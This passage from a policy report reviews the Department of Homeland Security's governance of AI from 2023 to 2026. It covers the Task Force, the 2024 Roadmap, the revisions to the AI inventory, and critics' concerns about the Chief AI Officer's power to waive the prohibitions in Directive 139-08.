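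GAO's finding also predates a major revision. OMB had told agencies to stop using any high-impact system that lacked the required safeguards by 3 April 2026, but DHS did not post its update until July, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*. DHS filled in most of the missing safeguard information but removed some that it had published before. Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool for travelers without giving a reason and deleted its safeguard entries. ICE moved its license plate reader, which had been operational since September 2025, back to pilot status and deleted its safeguard entries. The deleted entries had all read "in-progress", so the public lost little information about actual safeguards, but the inventory no longer shows that they were unfinished.

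Other changes made the inventory more informative. The Transportation Security Administration reclassified a screening tool as high-impact, and ICE named the vendor, risks and safeguards of a translation tool used in immigration interviews. The new entry showed that ICE had been using the translation tool since June 2025, about a year before the inventory listed it as deployed.

The revision makes it easier to understand the harsher charge in the summary of Levinson-Waldman and Stafford's article, that DHS and ICE failed to meet even the Trump administration's minimal transparency standards. That charge would be hard to reconcile with GAO's finding if it concerned only the fields in the January inventory. It more plausibly refers to the missed deadline and the deleted entries, which came after GAO's review.

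DHS did not respond to FedScoop's requests for comment before either of the 2026 articles. The closest it has come to a reply is giving reasons in the inventory for ratings like ELITE's. DHS did more to explain the previous inventory, publishing a blog post and a plain overview of each use, *The Department of Homeland Security Simplified Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2025). A comment process like the one promised in Objective 5.2 would have given critics of the ELITE entry a place to submit the officers' testimony and ask DHS to correct the description.

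## The 2023 Task Force, the 2024 Roadmap and later rules

On 20 April 2023, when DHS still had no plan for carrying out its AI strategy, Secretary Mayorkas signed a memorandum creating an AI Task Force. He announced it the next day in a speech at the Council on Foreign Relations. ChatGPT had come out less than five months earlier. Government Executive's *The Homeland Security Department Announces Its First-Ever AI Task Force* (2023) describes the group's job largely as studying the harms and possible uses of generative AI, but its assignments were more specific.

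### The Task Force

Mayorkas gave the Task Force four subjects to start with, according to FEDagent's *DHS Launches Artificial Intelligence Task Force, New Efforts on China Security*:

- trade, where AI would help screen cargo and identify goods made with forced labor;
- fentanyl, where it would help detect shipments, intercept the chemicals used to make the drug and target criminal networks;
- online child sexual abuse, where it would improve the forensic tools that investigators use to find victims and perpetrators;
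- critical infrastructure, where the Task Force would work with government, industry and academia to assess how AI affects the country's ability to protect it.

The infrastructure assignment was a study, much like Objective 1.3 of the 2020 strategy. The other assignments were uses of AI that a DHS component could build and test.

The two chairs were Dimitri Kusnezov, the under secretary for science and technology, and Eric Hysen, the department's chief information officer. Mayorkas gave the work to the heads of two technical offices, whereas the Office of Strategy, Policy, and Plans had led the 2020 strategy. Unlike the strategy, the memorandum made named people answerable for the results.

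Accounts of the deadline differ. FEDagent reports that the Task Force had 45 days to produce a concept of operations with milestones for the four assignments, and then had to submit a progress report every 60 days. ExecutiveGov gives 60 days for both the concept of operations and a progress report, and MeriTalk gives the same period for the milestones. Either way, the first plan was due in June 2023. That month Hysen told a Senate subcommittee that the Task Force was "still early in our work", according to the news site HSToday. None of these accounts mentions a duty to publish the reports, so the Task Force could have met the deadline without releasing anything to the public.

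Reactions in Congress were mixed. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, called the Task Force "a positive step". Representative Nancy Mace, the Republican who chaired a House subcommittee on technology, wrote to Mayorkas on 15 May that she wanted the Task Force to succeed but that it seemed to neglect border security (House Oversight Committee, 2023). More than 2.76 million people had crossed the southwest border illegally in fiscal year 2022, she wrote, yet the memorandum did not contain the terms "illegal immigration" or "border security".

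Mace was right about illegal immigration but not about the border as a whole, because two of the four assignments were border work. Officers screen cargo and look for fentanyl largely at ports and border crossings.

Mace also objected that the Task Force would add to an "already fragmented approach" to AI across the government. She cited the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a planned report from the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency and a pending order on investment in China. She wanted one approach that would complement the National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework. She did not mention that DHS already had an AI strategy, though as a Republican she could have criticized the Biden administration for leaving a Trump administration strategy without a plan. Perhaps she and her staff did not know about it. She asked for a staff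 briefing by 25 May, not a written answer, so any reply from DHS may have left no public record.

Mayorkas set up the Task Force for one year, with the option of an extension. It lasted longer, since the inspector general gave it the job of updating the strategy in a January 2025 audit. It may since have lapsed without an announcement, or its members may still meet. *DHS AI Task Force (AITF)*, a profile by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risks, lists Hysen and Kusnezov as chairs, but this describes the original Task Force and doesn't show whether it is still active. Press accounts of the department's AI rules in 2025 and 2026 discuss the Chief AI Officer but not the Task Force.

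### The policies of September 2023

The Task Force's first public products were two policies rather than tools for its four assignments. DHS announced them on 14 September 2023, the same day Mayorkas named Hysen the department's first Chief AI Officer. Hysen was to promote AI innovation and safety and advise the Secretary, while remaining chief information officer. Combining these roles made coordination easier, but it gave him an interest in the success of the systems whose safety he oversaw.

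Policy Statement 139-06 covered how DHS components bought and used AI. They could adopt AI only where it made their missions more effective, HSToday reports, and could not use it for "improper systemic, indiscriminate, or large-scale monitoring". The policy also called for a risk management framework to assess every use early in its life. Six senior officials were to set up the AI Policy Working Group, which would recommend a lasting form of governance. They were the heads of technology, research, procurement, privacy, civil rights, and the Office of Strategy, Policy, and Plans, which had led the 2020 strategy. DHS gave itself 12 months to replace the policy statement with a formal directive.

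The other policy, Directive 026-11, covered face recognition and was much more concrete. DHS would test every face recognition system for unintended bias and review the ones it already used. US citizens could opt out of certain uses outside law enforcement, and officers could not take enforcement action based on a match alone. The privacy and civil rights offices would help review new uses. In an emergency, the head of a component could ask the chief information officer for a 30-day provisional approval, with notice to both offices.

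The face recognition directive was still on the DHS website on 14 February 2025 but disappeared soon afterwards, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. The DHS page is now marked as archived. Removing the directive from the website did not by itself repeal it, but it made the rule allowing travelers to opt out harder to find.

### The Roadmap

The AI Roadmap of March 2024 was a one-year plan. According to Washington Technology's *DHS unveils new AI roadmap* (2024), its three lines of effort came from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. DHS would use AI in its own work while protecting civil liberties; promote AI safety and security nationwide, especially in critical infrastructure; and lead through partnerships with other agencies and companies. In their preface, Mayorkas and Hysen called it the "most detailed AI plan put forward by a federal agency to date".

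The 2024 roadmap was more detailed than the 2020 strategy. Federal News Network reported that the chief information officer would open an "AI sandbox", where a first group of staff could try large language models in their systems, and that DHS aimed to admit more users within a year. The Science and Technology Directorate would build a testbed to assess AI independently for components and outside partners, with a five-year plan for carrying it out. CISA would study how well AI finds and fixes security flaws in software and report to the Secretary. In an exercise called HackDHS, vetted researchers would look for weaknesses in the department's systems. DHS also planned to finish setting up an AI Safety and Security Board and to issue a new department-wide AI policy.

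Three components would each run a pilot with generative AI. DHS reported the results in October 2024, seven months later, and FedScoop summarized them.

| Component | What the pilot tested | What DHS reported |
|---|---|---|
| Citizenship and Immigration Services | Training officers to interview refugees, asylum seekers and other applicants | Officers reviewed the training positively; assessment would continue |
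| Homeland Security Investigations | Searching and summarizing case documents, for example on fentanyl and child exploitation | It would "continue to test and optimize" open-source models |
| Federal Emergency Management Agency | Helping local governments draft the hazard mitigation plans they need for certain grants | Teaching users about AI and getting feedback from communities was an "important first step" |

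DHS called all three tests successful, but the results it reported give little support for that. Officers can enjoy a training tool without becoming better interviewers, and in asylum cases a bad interview can have grave consequences. DHS said it planned to continue the investigators' pilot but reported no finding about accuracy or time saved. The emergency agency's result reads more like advice on how to begin than a test result. It may still be the most useful of the three, because it identifies an obstacle that a better model would not remove.

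DHS wanted to recruit 50 experts by the end of 2024 for a group it later called the AI Corps. Hysen described a "very aggressive recruitment approach", and the first recruits started in June. By late October DHS had hired 31, or 62 percent of the target, with two months left. That is a real achievement, since the department had to compete with industry for staff, as John Merrill of the Science and Technology Directorate had complained. The first director was Michael Boyce, a former OMB official who had helped write the section of Biden's order on the government's use of generative AI, according to DHS (2024).

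### Shared subjects and evidence of influence

The three efforts cover much of the same ground, but they differ in how precisely they assign the work.

| Point | 2020 strategy | 2023 Task Force | 2024 Roadmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Policy office tracks progress; most tasks fall to "DHS" or components | Two named chairs | Named offices for each main project |
| Deadlines | Review in 2024 | First plan in 45 or 60 days, then regular reports | Mostly the end of 2024 |
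| Named projects | None | Four assignments | Three pilots, sandbox, testbed, HackDHS |
| Workforce | Staff survey, training, fellowships | No hiring task reported | 50 new experts |
| Governance | Internal advisory council | Drafted the 2023 policies | New department-wide policy |
| Public trust | Communications plan, release of system information, public comment | Promise of AI tested for bias and "clearly explainable" | General aim of greater transparency |
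| Hostile use of AI | Monitor adversaries and act against them | Study of risks to infrastructure | CISA's study, HackDHS, safety board |

The later efforts were stronger on nearly every practical point. The exception is public trust, where the strategy had the most specific promises.

Similar subjects are poor evidence that one document shaped another. Any large department planning for AI in 2024 would have had to think about staff, computing power, bias and attacks, and Biden's order gave DHS duties on several of these. Better evidence would be a citation, a borrowed definition or an official's statement that the strategy guided a decision. The Science and Technology Directorate's 2021 plan cites the strategy and borrows a definition from it. Detailed press accounts of the Task Force memorandum and the Roadmap do not mention the 2020 strategy, but either document may still cite it, since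 reporters had no particular reason to look for a reference. However, Government Technology did look into the Roadmap's background, and it named Biden's order, the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* and the Task Force.

In its budget request for fiscal year 2025, DHS asked for $5 million to plan the infrastructure it needed for AI and to prepare its data for use in AI models. Both purposes are close to the 2020 strategy's objectives on computing and datasets, and the strategy was supposed to guide the AI budget. In the passage that the Future of Life Institute quotes, however, DHS justified the request by citing Biden's order, forthcoming OMB guidance, its own mission priorities and the Task Force's charter rather than the strategy.

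Ten months after the Roadmap came out, the inspector general reported that DHS still had no implementation plan for the strategy. One could argue that the Roadmap was that plan under a new name, since it had the projects, offices and dates that the strategy lacked, but the auditors evidently disagreed. The Roadmap set out a year's work under Biden's order, and much of what the strategy had promised, such as the staff survey and the comment process, is missing from accounts of it.

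Two facts suggest that the strategy was connected to DHS's later work on AI. The Task Force was working on updates to the strategy in early 2025, so at least some officials still treated it as current. The 2023 policy statement is also based on Executive Order 13960, which Nick Reese and other DHS staff helped develop while they were writing the strategy. They may therefore have influenced the later rules mainly through the president's order, and a DHS official in 2023 could follow their principles without reading the strategy.

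The Homeland Security Advisory Council's March 2023 assignment was to advise on an AI strategy. Mayorkas made the Task Force responsible for reviewing and implementing whatever the council recommended, but the Task Force had not finished a new strategy by the time he left office. The Chief AI Officer gave DHS a central figure for AI, but his original duties were to promote and advise, whereas the council's subcommittee on missions wanted a central office with enforcement power.

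### The 2025 directive and the waiver

On 15 January 2025, DHS issued Directive 139-08, the formal directive it had promised, about five months late and five days before President Trump returned to office. It was probably also the new policy planned in the Roadmap, in which case it missed that target by two weeks. The directive replaced the 2023 policy statement and added rules for buying, testing and operating AI and for reporting incidents. Edwards (2025), in *DHS Releases Directive on AI Use & Acquisition*, reports that it put the Chief AI Officer in charge of AI governance and oversight, so the post was no longer only advisory.

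The directive also contained a longer list of prohibited uses, according to FedScoop's *New DHS AI directive sets prohibited uses, expands acquisition governance*. Staff could not rely on AI output as the sole basis for an enforcement action or for denying government benefits, nor use AI for "unlawful or improper" mass surveillance or to support decisions that improperly considered race, religion, emotional state or predictions of future behavior. These limits are useful, but their wording is open to interpretation. An officer who approves an AI recommendation after a brief look can say that the output was not the sole basis for the decision, and the directive's critics and users may disagree about which surveillance is improper.

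The new administration kept the directive but changed the policy around it. On 3 April 2025, OMB director Russell Vought told agencies in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, that they were "empowered to drive AI innovation" (Vought, 2025). DHS wrote its next AI strategy, in September 2025, to comply with the memorandum. The auditors had asked for an updated strategy eight months earlier, which may also have influenced DHS, but OMB's requirement is enough to explain the document. DHS was under no such requirement when it wrote the 2020 strategy.

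A revised Directive 139-08 took effect in September 2026, and DHS released it quietly in October. In *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, Wilkinson (2026) found that it mostly matched the 2025 version and kept the ban on improper large-scale surveillance. DHS removed or edited passages on equity, underserved communities and sustainability. The chief privacy officer no longer has to ensure that AI "does not erode" privacy protections, only that it complies with them. DHS must also share its AI models and code within the government and publish code as open source. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, thought this could be a real gain for transparency but worried that a DHS component would reuse a model built for a different mission without a new privacy and civil rights analysis.

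The most disputed change is a provision that lets the Chief AI Officer waive any requirement in the directive, including the prohibitions. "A rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule," Bowman said. He objected that a waiver can last indefinitely, that DHS need not tell Congress or the public about it, and that neither the privacy office nor the civil rights office reviews it independently. A waiver must still be "consistent with law, regulation, and government-wide policy", but Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center called the provision "a loophole big enough to drive a truck through" because a capable official could always explain away a conflict with other policies.

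According to Axios (2025), DHS had already said under Biden that chief AI officers could waive assessments of privacy and civil rights risks if the assessments got in the way of law enforcement or national security. Laura MacCleery of UnidosUS, a Latino civil rights organization, had urged Biden to close that loophole because it could be misused in immigration enforcement. The 2026 provision goes further by allowing waivers of the bans as well as the assessments.

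The stated limit on the DHS waiver protects some rules more than the critics acknowledge, but it does very little for others. OMB's safeguards for high-impact AI are government-wide policy, so the Chief AI Officer cannot use the DHS waiver to bypass them, although Axios notes that OMB's own guidance permits waivers for critical agency operations. Rules that exist only in the directive have no such protection. If a form of mass tracking is legal and OMB allows it, the only obstacle may be a DHS ban that the Chief AI Officer can waive.

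Some power to grant exemptions is defensible, because no drafter can foresee every emergency. But DHS's earlier face recognition directive, from 2023, was more careful. It limited emergency approvals to 30 days and required notice to the privacy and civil rights offices. According to Bowman, the new waiver has no time limit and needs no independent review by those offices.

In September 2026 ICE awarded Thomson Reuters Special Services a $125 million contract for services that would let it monitor a million people and identify potential crime and fraud before it happens. Documents obtained by the legal group Democracy Forward show that DHS had been working on the surveillance system with another contractor, CACI, since at least 2020. An ICE spokesperson told Wilkinson that the agency would check any AI used under the contract for consistency with the revised directive. This does not rule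 out a waiver, because a use exempted by the Chief AI Officer would also be consistent with the directive. Wilkinson does not report that the officer has granted a waiver, but the public might not find out about one because there is no duty to give notice.
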